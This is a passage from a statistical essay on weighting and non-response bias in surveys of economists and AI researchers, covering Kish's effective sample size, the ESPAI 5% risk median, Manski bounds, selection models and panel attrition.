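In this example, each experienced North American counts for almost ten times as much as a less experienced person elsewhere, so the result depends heavily on eight people. Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the cost. If everyone's answer has the same variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the variance of the weighted mean is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum. A simple random sample of n people has a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives

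**Kish's effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights**

With equal weights, this is the number of respondents. With the final raked weights above, it is about 55 out of 100.

Trimming limits the largest weights. Suppose the four groups' mean forecasts for annual economic growth are 3.0%, 3.5%, 4.0% and 4.5%, in the order of the table. The raw mean is 4.07% and the raked mean is 3.66%. Capping the weights at 3 raises the effective size from 55 to 62 and changes the mean to 3.70%. This loses a tenth of the correction but improves precision somewhat, which is a reasonable trade-off here. It would be less reasonable if the eight people's views differed more from everyone else's.

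Bao and colleagues limited the weights by raising any estimated chance of answering below 2% to 2% and by cutting the top 1% of weights to the 99th percentile. A scientist with a 0.5% true chance of answering would therefore have received at most a quarter of the weight the formula gives. Such limits weaken the correction most for the people who are hardest to recruit.

Kish's formula can also overstate the loss of precision from weighting. It assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, but organisers choose which characteristics to weight on because they expect them to be related to the answers. Little and Vartivarian show that weighting on a strong predictor of opinion can make an estimate more precise, even when the weights vary a lot.

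Weighting can leave a substantial bias in place, as a simulation by Sarig and colleagues shows. They simulated 1,000 survey answers about happiness, with a true population mean of 56.3, and built the data so that gender, age and income affected happiness in the same way among respondents as in the population. Weighting raised the mean from 48.6 to 53.4, which removed a little over 60% of the bias, and cut the effective sample size to 527. The 95% interval, 52.2 to 54.6, excluded the true mean. Some of the imbalance between respondents and the population remained after weighting, partly because the software limits large adjustments to reduce noise. Weighting would probably do worse in a real survey of AI experts, because researchers can't ensure that the characteristics they have data on are the right ones to use.

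### A survey that took eight hours

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The organisers paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and offered ten prizes of $500 for the best explanations.

Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) completed the survey: 90 economists, 30 people from AI companies and 27 AI policy researchers. Of the 54 superforecasters contacted, 38 completed it. The final expert sample included the 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers who met the survey's criteria.

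The economists came from three groups: people who study the economics of AI, people who study growth and technology, and well-known economists such as Nobel laureates. The organisers found them through publication records, conference programmes, leading economics departments and an existing panel of prominent economists. For the lists drawn from publications, they started with the most-cited authors.

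Karger and colleagues had an AI agent, with help from human assistants, search the web for public information so they could compare participants with everyone on the list. An agent makes it practical to look up thousands of people, where earlier surveys used samples of a few hundred.

| Characteristic | Participants | Sampling frame | Used for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 26% | 57% | Yes |
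| Based in North America | 35% | 55% | Yes |
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% | Yes |
| Aged 45 or over | 38% | 64% | No |
| Women | 17% | 21% | No |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% | No |
| No article in a top-five economics journal | 63% | 44% | No |
| Works on the economics of AI | 35% | 22% | No |
| Well-known economist | 3% | 11% | No |

The participants were much less senior than the people invited. This is probably partly because the task took eight hours and paid $800, which is worth more to a junior academic than to a famous one.

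With only 69 economists, the organisers could weight on very few characteristics. They dropped those that overlapped with others, gave priority to those with large gaps, and raked on experience (up to 10 years, 11 to 20, and more than 20) and continent (North America, Europe and elsewhere). By Little and Vartivarian's reasoning, the size of the gap is the weaker criterion, though Karger and colleagues started from characteristics that could plausibly affect forecasts. The weights add up to one, so they averaged 0.0145, and they ranged from 0.0047 to 0.0609. The economist with the largest weight therefore counted 13 times as much as the one with the smallest.

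### What the weighting changed

The survey asked for forecasts under several assumptions about AI. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

| Forecast | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
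| Annual GDP growth to 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth to 2050, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth to 2050, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation in 2030, all things considered | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Participation in 2050, all things considered | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid scenario | 60.0% | 59.1% |
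| Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Each growth forecast is an annual average over the five years before the date. Weighting lowered the rapid scenario's forecasts for both growth and labour force participation. Experienced and North American economists therefore seem to expect less extra growth from very capable AI, but more people leaving the workforce. These expectations are compatible, and they are a reason not to assume that the missing experts are simply more sceptical.

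Karger and colleagues describe the effect of weighting as minimal in one part of the paper, and as moderate to large for labor force participation in another. The second description is better, because weighting increases the fall in participation that the median economist expects by 2050 in the rapid scenario from 4.6 points to 7.6, or by about two-thirds.

They add that these changes lie well within the forecasters' own ranges of uncertainty. But those ranges describe how unsure economists are about the economy of 2050, so they are little help in judging how accurately the survey measures economists' views, which weighting is meant to improve.

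Most readers will also see the weighted figures rather than the unweighted ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a public summary of the paper, gives 3.5% growth and 55% participation, and mentions the weighting in one sentence near the end. It calculates that 3.5% growth would produce an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050. By the same arithmetic, the unweighted 4.0% would produce about $61 trillion.

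Kish's formula measures how much these weighted results depend on a few people. The numbers below correspond to the published percentages for experience, and the weights match respondents to the people invited on experience only.

| Experience | Participants | Share of participants | Share of frame | Weight | People × weight² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 21 | 31% | 15% | 0.49 | 5.1 |
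| 11–20 years | 30 | 44% | 28% | 0.64 | 12.4 |
| More than 20 years | 18 | 26% | 57% | 2.19 | 85.9 |

The weights add up to 69 and the last column to 103.5, so the effective sample size is 69² ÷ 103.5, or 46. This widens the margins of error by about 22%. If experience and continent were unrelated among the participants, weighting on both would reduce the effective size to about 39. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the largest published weight is 4.2 times the average, compared with 3.4 times if the two were unrelated.

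With an effective sample size of 46, the 95% interval for a median runs from roughly the 36th to the 64th percentile of the answers. The 18 most experienced economists account for 57% of the weight, so the 2050 participation forecast could have moved by a point or more if a few different people from that group had volunteered. The correction is plausibly in the right direction, but its exact size is uncertain.

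### What the weights left out

The gap in specialism may matter more than some of the gaps that the weights closed. Economists who study AI were 35% of participants and 22% of the frame. If they expected growth to be one point higher than other economists did, their overrepresentation would raise the mean by 0.13 points, and weighting on experience and continent wouldn't necessarily remove this. Specialism is also the data's closest proxy for interest in AI, which could affect both people's forecasts and their willingness to spend eight hours making them.

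Citations are a smaller worry because economists with long careers tend to have more of them, so giving experienced economists more weight also partly corrects for the shortage of highly cited ones. It can't make up for the shortage of prominent economists, however. Only two participants were well-known economists, and weighting them to their 11% share of the frame would have given each about 3.8 times the average weight, before any adjustment for experience or region. No participant had more than ten articles in the top five journals, compared with 4% of the frame, so the survey has no answers from that group to weight.

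The recorded characteristics can be wrong. An AI agent could confuse two people with the same name, or miss the early career of someone whose first publications aren't online. Mistakes about participants distort the weights most, because there are so few participants. If the agent had put two of the 18 most experienced economists in the middle group, the weight of the other 16 would have risen from 2.19 to 2.46. Organisers can easily reduce this risk by asking participants to confirm their own details. They should also have people recheck a random sample of non-participants, since an error that is more common in one group creates a false difference between participants and non-participants.

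The people invited may also differ from the target population. After checks, Karger and colleagues kept only 69 of the 90 economists who finished the survey. If similar numbers of non-participants would have failed the same checks but stayed in the frame, the weights match the sample partly to people outside the target population. The frame also reflects the organisers' choices. They invited a random 1,000 of the 2,203 eligible people on one list and all 636 on another, so matching the people invited does not make the results representative of economists in general.

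### Groups too small to weight

Karger and colleagues didn't weight the AI experts' answers because the samples were too small, although they plan to extend the method later. They say these results should be read as describing the people who took part, not AI professionals in general. Not weighting was sensible because, with 27 industry professionals, a few large weights could have made the result depend on three or four people.

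However, leaving answers unweighted is also a decision about how much each group counts. Most of the paper's results combine the industry and policy professionals as "AI experts", which gives industry 52% of the total. The organisers invited about 2,200 people from industry and 594 from policy (before removing duplicates), so weighting the answers to match the people invited would raise industry's share to 79%. Neither share is obviously right. The organisers aimed for 50 participants from each group, and a roughly even mix is a reasonable way to define "AI experts". The numbers invited reflect how many people the organisers had to approach to get enough answers.

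Multilevel regression with post-stratification is an alternative for sparse groups. The analyst first fits a model that predicts answers from characteristics such as experience, region and specialism. Where a cell has few respondents, the model relies mostly on patterns across the whole sample. The analyst then averages the predictions, counting each cell according to its size in the frame:

**estimate = sum of (people invited in the cell × predicted answer) ÷ total people invited**

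In a simple version, the prediction for a cell with n respondents is a weighted average of their mean answer and the value predicted by the general pattern. Their mean gets a weight of n ÷ (n + k), where k is the variance of answers within cells divided by the variance between cells that the pattern doesn't explain. Suppose two well-known economists forecast 2% growth on average, the general pattern predicts 4%, and k is 4. The economists' mean gets a weight of one-third, so the prediction is 3.3%. With 20 such economists, it would be 2.3%.

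Analysts can also use a model of this kind to produce weights. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) compares such weights with raking and post-stratification on samples drawn from census survey data for New York adults, including a case with many unbalanced cells. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) describes a compromise between raking and post-stratification, with weights that match the separate totals and come as close as possible to matching the full set of cells.

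The regression approach takes more work in a survey with many questions, because the analyst must fit and check a regression for each one, whereas one set of weights serves them all. With a few dozen respondents, the estimates also depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about k. The method still treats non-response as ignorable, because it uses the views of economists who agreed to spend eight hours on a survey about AI to predict those of Nobel laureates who did not take part.

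## Testing results when opinion itself affects who answers

Weighting can correct for uneven response across countries or career lengths, but not for the effect of researchers' opinions on whether they answer. Critics of the 2023 ESPAI suspected this kind of bias. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to take part, the survey's best-known result, a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, could be too high.

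### The dispute over the 5% median

In January 2024 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, posted a summary called *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, "lilly," replied that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered it differently. The commenter thought the loaded subject made bias especially likely, and noted that several medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. Grace asked where this view of researchers came from and why it was less biased than a survey. The commenter cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results didn't match the level of concern among colleagues. The 2,778 respondents are a much better sample than two professors and their colleagues, but they may still be unrepresentative.

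Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He objected that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His complaint concerns the quality of the questions, not participation bias, which only refusals like Dietterich's can cause.

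AI Impacts has several replies to the concern that opinions about AI risk affected who answered its survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about those impacts gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

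### How much the replies prove

The vague invitation could hide the subject only from people who didn't already know the survey. Dietterich evidently knew it, since he compared the questions with those of "previous years". AI Impacts thinks that few people recognise the survey or its organisers, and reports that only four respondents mentioned Katja Grace in their written comments in 2024. However, that count misses anyone who recognised her name and didn't respond. A better argument against this bias is that the 2016 survey also had a median of 5%, with a higher response rate, when the organisers were much less well known.

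The invitation also had no influence over people once they opened the survey. Of those who opened it, 492 (15%) looked at it and left. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since many of them probably left before the page that mentioned extinction. If only three-quarters would have answered below 5%, the share would be about 53%.

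AI Impacts infers from the 95% completion rate that few people refused the survey because of the extinction questions, since questions that put people off in advance should also make people quit on reaching them. This is a reasonable inference about mild dislike, but quitting partway is harder than refusing at the start. Someone who reaches an irritating question after ten minutes has already done most of the work for a $50 reward, so they have more reason to continue than someone deciding whether to begin.

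Respondents with a particular interest in the subject can't alone have produced the median of 5%, however overrepresented they were. They made up 10.3% of respondents, and 57.8% of all respondents gave at least 5%. Even if everyone in the interested group did so, the share among the rest would be (57.8 − 10.3) ÷ 89.7, or 53%, so the median without them would still be 5%.

But the 10.3% figure includes only respondents in the highest of five categories. Grace and colleagues report that 1,113 respondents, about 40%, had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". In the survey, "a lot" meant enough to have one's own views, and people with views may be more willing to share them.

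The paper gives conflicting figures for how worried this larger group was. One table lists its median probability of extremely bad outcomes as 5%, but another shows 71% of its members giving such outcomes more than a 10% chance. The 71% is probably an error. If it were correct, almost nobody who had thought "a moderate amount" would have given 10% or more, because the other groups would account for nearly all the respondents who did.

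The most persuasive reply is the 5% median among the 621 people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn in someone who has barely considered it. The comparison still leaves three gaps:

- **These 621 people also chose to take part.** Suppose that 45% of all researchers who had thought little about the subject would give at least 5%, and that a vague unease made them 1.5 times as likely to answer as the rest. They would then be 55% of the respondents in this group. The survey would report a median of 5% for the group when the true median was lower.
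- **Committed sceptics are missing.** Someone who has thought hard about the subject and refuses, as Dietterich did, appears in neither group. Comparing two groups of respondents can't show how many such people there are.
- **Many people answer with round numbers.** About 20% of respondents gave a figure from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of them presumably wrote 5%. One group in which 51% give at least 5% and another in which 60% do could therefore both have a median of 5%.

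Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Zhang and colleagues found a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. ESPAI found 5% among authors from the same two conferences in both 2016 and 2022, so a lasting change in opinion can't explain the gap. Different people may have answered the 2019 survey, or its other questions may have put respondents in a different frame of mind. Either way, the 5% median seems to depend partly on who runs the survey and how.

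### Worst-case bounds

Since the late 1980s the economist Charles Manski has developed a way to calculate what a survey shows without any assumption about the people who didn't answer. If r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents who hold a view, the lowest possible share in the whole group comes from supposing that no non-respondent holds it, and the highest from supposing that they all do:

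**lowest share = r × s**

**highest share = r × s + (1 − r)**

In the 2023 ESPAI, 15% of those contacted responded, and 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone contacted is therefore between 5.7% (0.15 × 38%), if no nonrespondents would give such an answer, and 90.7% (5.7% + 85%), if all of them would. The range is 85 points wide because 85% didn't respond, and only a higher response rate would narrow it.

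Even at the lower bound, about 1,000 published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts says that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. These responses contradict that claim, whatever the non-respondents believe. The median has no useful worst-case bounds, because when fewer than half of the people invited answer, the rest could put it anywhere from 0% to 100%.

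AI Impacts' own bound on the median is much narrower because it accounts only for people who started the survey and then dropped out. A share can be bounded the same way. Of the 2,778 people who started, 2,704 answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. Whatever the other 74 would have answered, the share of starters who put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more is between 37.0% and 39.7%.

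If an organiser must publish one number without assuming anything about non-respondents, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the worst-case bounds. For ESPAI this is 48.2%, which can't be wrong by more than 42.5 points, whereas the published 38% could be wrong by up to 52.7. But when few people respond, the midpoint depends little on the answers received. Dominitz and Manski apply it to a 2024 election poll with a response rate of about 1.4%, in which 54.4% of respondents who named one of the two main candidates preferred Donald Trump. The midpoint is 50.1%, and it would have been close to 50% whatever the respondents had said.

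Assumptions about non-respondents can narrow the bounds, and readers can judge whether to accept them. If between 20% and 55% of ESPAI's non-respondents would have given at least 10%, the share among everyone invited is between 22.7% and 52.5%. This range is wide, but it rules out both a very small share and a large majority.

### The tipping point

A tipping-point calculation finds how strongly opinion would have to affect participation to overturn a result. The analyst then judges whether an effect that large is plausible.

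Let p be the true share of people who hold a view, and suppose they answer k times as often as everyone else. For every p × k holders who answer, 1 − p others do. The share of respondents who hold the view is then

s = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives

**true share = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))**

In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least 10%. If they were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, the true share is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 1.5 × 0.60), or 31%. If the others were 1.5 times as likely to answer, k is 1 ÷ 1.5 and the true share is 50%. Christiano put the two shares at 30% and 50%.

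The table applies the formula to the published shares for both thresholds.

| How many times as often holders of the view answer (k) | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 67% | 48% |
| 1 (no effect) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 54% | 34% |
| 1.38 | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |

If people who would give at least 5% are k times as likely to respond as the rest, their share falls from 58% of respondents to half of everyone invited when k is 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or 1.38. If k is higher, the true median is below 5%. With an overall response rate of 15%, a k of 1.38 means response rates of 17.4% among people who would give at least 5% and 12.6% among the rest. Nobody running the survey would notice a gap of about five percentage points.

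The finding that many researchers take the danger seriously is much more robust. Among respondents, 38% put the chance at 10% or higher. For the true share to be only 10%, researchers with that view would have to be about 5.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

### Which values of k are plausible

Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, for two reasons. The survey was presented as about progress in AI, so there was no obvious reason for opinions about risk to hugely affect who took part. The largest demographic differences in response, such as those between academics and industry staff, were only a factor of about 1.5.

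He also mentioned the "piranha problem", a statistical argument that many large, independent effects on the same outcome can't easily coexist. A researcher's workload, spam filter, need for money and mood could all affect whether they answer. If each of these doubled the chance of a reply, replies would be far more predictable than they are. The argument makes a large effect of opinion less likely, but it doesn't rule out one unusually strong influence. It is also only weak evidence against k = 1.38, which requires a correlation of only about 0.07 between holding the view and answering.

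Direct evidence on how opinion affects participation is scarce. In Steinert and Ruggeri's survey about trials, a close match with the topic made scholars almost four times as likely to answer. But researchers can easily tell whether they have written about a particular trial, while ESPAI's invitation gave much weaker clues of a match. Its $50 payment should also have reduced the effect of interest in the subject. On the other hand, researchers who studied in Asia gave extinction a higher median probability than others, and people in Asia answered slightly less often, which would push k below 1.

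AI Impacts accepts that some people refuse to respond because of their opinions. It mentions an informal poll suggesting that this could explain something like 10% of non-response, though it considers even that unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have given less than 5%, and the other 90% resembled respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53% and the median would stay at 5%. The median would drop below 5% only if such sceptics made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. The poll's own figure was two people out of twelve (17%), but that sample is too small to settle the matter, and the two weren't necessarily sceptics about extinction.

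I would not expect k to be above 1.5, given the vague invitation and the payment, but a value of 1.4 would be unremarkable.

The true median could therefore be below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%, but the share giving at least 10% would probably still be above a quarter.

Christiano added that non-response interferes less with comparisons between questions or years. Under the formula, this holds as long as k stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If k was 1.5 in both years, the true share fell from 38% to 29%, a similar drop. But if k was 1.5 in 2022 and 1 in 2023, the true share was 38% both times and opinion didn't change. Organisers who want to compare years therefore have good reason to keep the invitation, payment and reminders the same.

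### Heckman's selection model

The tipping-point formula needs a value of k from outside the data. The selection model that the economist James Heckman published in 1979 tries to estimate the link between opinion and participation instead. It has two equations:

**willingness to answer = a + b × known traits + c × payment + u**

**opinion = d + e × known traits + v**

A person answers if their willingness is above zero, and the analyst sees opinions only for people who answer. The terms u and v stand for all influences other than the known traits, such as a quiet week or a gloomy temperament. The model assumes that u and v follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with correlation τ (tau). If τ is zero, non-response is ignorable. If τ is positive, people who are unusually willing to answer also tend to give unusually high probabilities.

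Among people with the same traits and payment, the model implies that

**respondents' mean = true mean + τ × σ × λ**

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion, and λ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off for answering, divided by the response rate. λ is 1.76 at a response rate of 10%, 1.55 at 15% and 0.97 at 40%. It falls as the response rate rises because a survey with few respondents includes only the people most willing to answer. With a response rate of 15%, a σ of 15 points and a τ of 0.1, the survey's mean would be 2.3 points too high.

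The analyst needs a variable that changes willingness to answer but has no effect on opinion. Country and seniority don't qualify, because they could affect both. Without such a variable, the estimate of τ depends entirely on assuming a bell-shaped distribution, which fits ESPAI's answers poorly. They bunch at round numbers and have a long upper tail, with a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. The estimate of τ could therefore reflect that tail rather than who didn't respond.

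### What randomised payment adds

A randomly assigned payment can supply the missing variable. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) requires that the incentive affect response rates but not the responses. Randomly chosen groups have the same true mean, apart from chance, so under that condition any further difference between the paid and unpaid groups' answers must come from who answered. The condition would fail if people who answer for money fill in the form more carelessly.

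Suppose that 10% of an unpaid group answer, with a mean of 10%, and 15% of a paid group answer, with a mean of 9.5%. The model gives two equations with two unknowns:

10 = true mean + 1.755 × τσ

9.5 = true mean + 1.554 × τσ

Subtracting one from the other gives a τσ of about 2.5 and a true mean of about 5.6%. A half-point difference between the groups produces a correction of about four points, so small chance differences change the estimate a lot. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error would be about 31 points either way, which makes the estimate useless.

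Larger differences in payment make the test much more precise. If 8% of people responded without payment and 40% responded for $400, two groups of 1,000 would give a margin of about 4.7 points. The payments would cost about $160,000, more than ESPAI paid all its respondents in 2023. Splitting the whole list of working addresses between the two offers would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points but cost nearly $1.5 million.

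ESPAI's payment pilot met the condition for only four days, after which the organisers offered the unpaid group $50 too. With about 1,000 people in each group, a selection model based on answers from those four days would probably be as imprecise as the first example.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) shows that the model can fail even with good data. It used a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults, assigned payments at random and linked the survey to official records, so the researchers could check the true averages for the whole sample, including people who never answered. Participants differed substantially from non-participants, and adjusting for many known characteristics did little to close the gap.

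Higher payments raised the response rate but made the bias worse, because the extra people they attracted were even less like the non-participants. Dutz and colleagues then tried existing corrections, including worst-case bounds and selection models. Some gave very wide ranges that contained the true value, and others gave wrong answers.

Dutz and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of non-participant. Active non-participants saw the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, while passive ones never saw it and might have taken part if they had. The two kinds differed from participants in opposite directions, so a model with a single scale of willingness couldn't describe them both. Their own model also used the timing of reminder emails, since a reminder can reach someone who missed the invitation. Its estimates were closer to the truth and its ranges were narrower.

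Surveys of AI researchers probably also have both kinds of nonrespondents. Dietterich declined after reading the questions, while other researchers presumably never read their invitations among hundreds of other emails. A future ESPAI could assign both payments and reminder dates at random, which would help separate the two groups. Even then, $400 might not persuade someone who objects to the questions on principle.

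### Pattern-mixture models

A selection model describes how opinion affects the chance of answering. A pattern-mixture model starts from the other end and describes how the opinions of people who answered differ from those of people who didn't. The analyst fits one model to the respondents, assumes a gap δ (delta) between them and non-respondents with the same known traits, and combines the two groups in proportion to their size. In the simplest case, with no traits, this rearranges the bias formula from the first section:

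**mean of everyone invited = respondents' mean − (1 − r) × δ**

For ESPAI's true mean to be 5% instead of the published 9%, non-respondents would have to average 4.3%, which is 4.7 points (δ) below respondents and less than half their figure.

The two approaches can express the same assumption. The tipping point of k = 1.38 means that the response rate is 17.4% among people who would give at least 5% and 12.6% among the rest. In a pattern-mixture model, this means that 58% of respondents give at least 5%, while about 49% of non-respondents would. Many readers will find the second version easier to judge because it describes what non-respondents think.

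A pattern-mixture model can't estimate δ from the answers, so an analyst can choose a narrow range to defend a result or a wide one to attack it. Using a single δ also applies the same gap to everyone who didn't answer. If 80% of non-respondents missed the email and think like respondents, while the other 20% refused and average seven points lower, the overall δ is 1.4 points and the true mean is 7.8%. Applying the seven-point gap to every non-respondent would give about 3%.

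Organisers can limit this freedom by choosing the range of δ before they see any answers. They could ask several researchers with opposing views on AI risk how far non-respondents are likely to differ from respondents, register the full range of replies, and publish the result at both ends of that range. If the main finding holds across the whole range, critics would need to explain why they expect a larger gap than any of those researchers did.

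## Repeated surveys and panels that lose members

In 2022, ESPAI respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. The change may have occurred because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers answered. A panel surveys the same people each time but gradually loses some of them, so its results raise the same doubt.

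### How an average can move when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a panel has 100 members. Fifty worried members give an AI catastrophe a probability of 12% and fifty sceptics give it 2%, so the mean is 7%. Before the second round, 25 of the sceptics leave. The other 75 members give the same answers as before, but the mean rises to (50 × 12 + 25 × 2) ÷ 75, or 8.7%. The median rises even more, from 7% to 12%, because worried members are now the majority. A newspaper could wrongly report that experts had become more worried.

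The way to detect this is to look separately at the stayers, the people who answered both rounds. The change in the published mean then splits into three parts:

**total change = change among stayers + effect of leavers + effect of joiners**

**effect of leavers = leavers' share of round one × (stayers' round-one mean − leavers' round-one mean)**

**effect of joiners = joiners' share of round two × (joiners' mean − stayers' round-two mean)**

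In the example, suppose everyone who stays lowers their forecast by one percentage point, and the organisers replace the 25 leavers with newcomers whose forecasts average 10%. The published mean rises from 7% to 8.25%.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers change their minds | 7.67 − 8.67 | −1.00 |
| Sceptics leave | 0.25 × (8.67 − 2) | +1.67 |
| Newcomers join | 0.25 × (10 − 7.67) | +0.58 |
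| Total | 8.25 − 7 | +1.25 |

The published average rose even though every person who answered twice had become less worried.

The parts add up exactly to the total change, but the first part measures only the change among people who stayed in the panel. If the sceptics left because the year's news had made them even more sceptical, the stayers' one-point fall understates how far opinion moved in the original group.

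Readers can instead follow individual forecasters who are well known. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* takes this approach because an aggregate can shift solely because different people are forecasting. It describes how, during 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of AI Futures moved their dates for AGI later, and how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. These are certainly changes of mind, though three people can't represent a field.

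### New respondents each year: ESPAI

ESPAI invites a new list of authors for each survey, so comparing its results across years means comparing different groups of people. The 2022 list came from two venues and the 2023 list from six, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues.

A rough calculation supports the view that the new venues don't explain the 13-year shift. If they supplied half of the 2023 respondents, that half would have had to expect such machines 26 years earlier than the other half to produce the shift on its own, which is too large a gap for the two groups' opinions to be called similar. A change in the regional mix can't explain the shift either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave dates about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even going from no such respondents to only such respondents would move the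 date by only about 11 years.

The organisers also asked the question in two ways. Some respondents gave the probability that such machines would exist after a fixed number of years, and others gave the number of years until the probability reached a fixed level. In 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away in answers to the first version and 17 years away in answers to the second. A different mix of versions could therefore have changed the combined forecast, but even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

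The excitement over ChatGPT may also have drawn a new kind of person into AI research. This can't have had much effect on the 2023 survey, because the people on its list had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The excitement could still have changed which authors on the list answered.

Most of the 13-year shift therefore probably reflects a real change of opinion, though its exact size is less certain. Among the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year.

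### Going back to the people who answered in 2016

Zhang and colleagues invited new authors to their 2019 survey and also wrote again to all 352 respondents from the 2016 ESPAI. Of these, 84 replied (24%), and 49 gave answers that the team could match to their 2016 answers. The 2016 survey had gone to 1,634 authors, so the matched group was 3% of the people originally invited.

| Who answered | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2019 |
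|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of authors | 2058 | 2060 |
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |

The separate samples suggest that opinion hardly changed, while the matched group's forecast was 14 years later than before. That group had only 49 people, so the shift could be due to chance. It also depended on the question wording. Forecasts moved clearly later among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, but not among those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

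The two rows also come from slightly different questions. The team gave re-contacted participants the 2016 definition, which required machines to beat human workers at every task. It gave new participants an easier target, which was to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should produce an earlier date, so the new wording may have hidden a shift towards later dates in the separate samples.

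The 49 people weren't typical of the 2016 respondents. Their 2016 date was 2062, four years later than the whole group's date of 2058. Comparing all the 2016 respondents with the 49 people in 2019 would therefore show a shift of 18 years, from 2058 to 2076, but only 14 of those years would come from changed answers. The 49 people's 2016 date may have been later partly because fewer of them took their first degree in Asia. People who did so gave much earlier dates in 2016, and they were 14% of those who replied in 2019 and 29% of those who didn't. However, this difference was no longer clear once the analysis took other characteristics into account.

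### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Drop-out is a bigger problem when one kind of participant leaves faster than another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a documented record of accurate forecasting) estimated threats to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their forecasts. Reportedly, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

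If those figures are right, a tournament that began with 100 experts and 100 superforecasters would have ended with 49 experts and 81 superforecasters. Suppose the experts averaged 5% on some risk and the superforecasters 1%. The combined mean would fall from 3% to 2.5% even if nobody changed their forecast. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this error, but dropout can also bias the average within a group. If the most worried experts tired of arguing with sceptics and dropped out first, the experts' average would fall too, and the debate would appear to have brought the two groups closer together.

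Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, as in many ways a follow-up to this tournament. LEAP has no teams or debates. Members answer each survey of five or six questions once, and have to answer all or nearly all of the questions. This is much less work for busy people, and it removes one way members could influence each other.

### Who stays in LEAP

LEAP recruits computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues count 280 participants from the list of 4,013 invited experts, or 7%. The published panel has 339 experts. The other 59 presumably joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited.

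Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters receive half as much. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number who answered the second survey, in August and September 2025. The table compares those counts with the number who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Completed at least one survey | Completed the second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
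| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% |
| AI company staff | 76 | 57 | 75% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 | 82% |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 82% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 97% |
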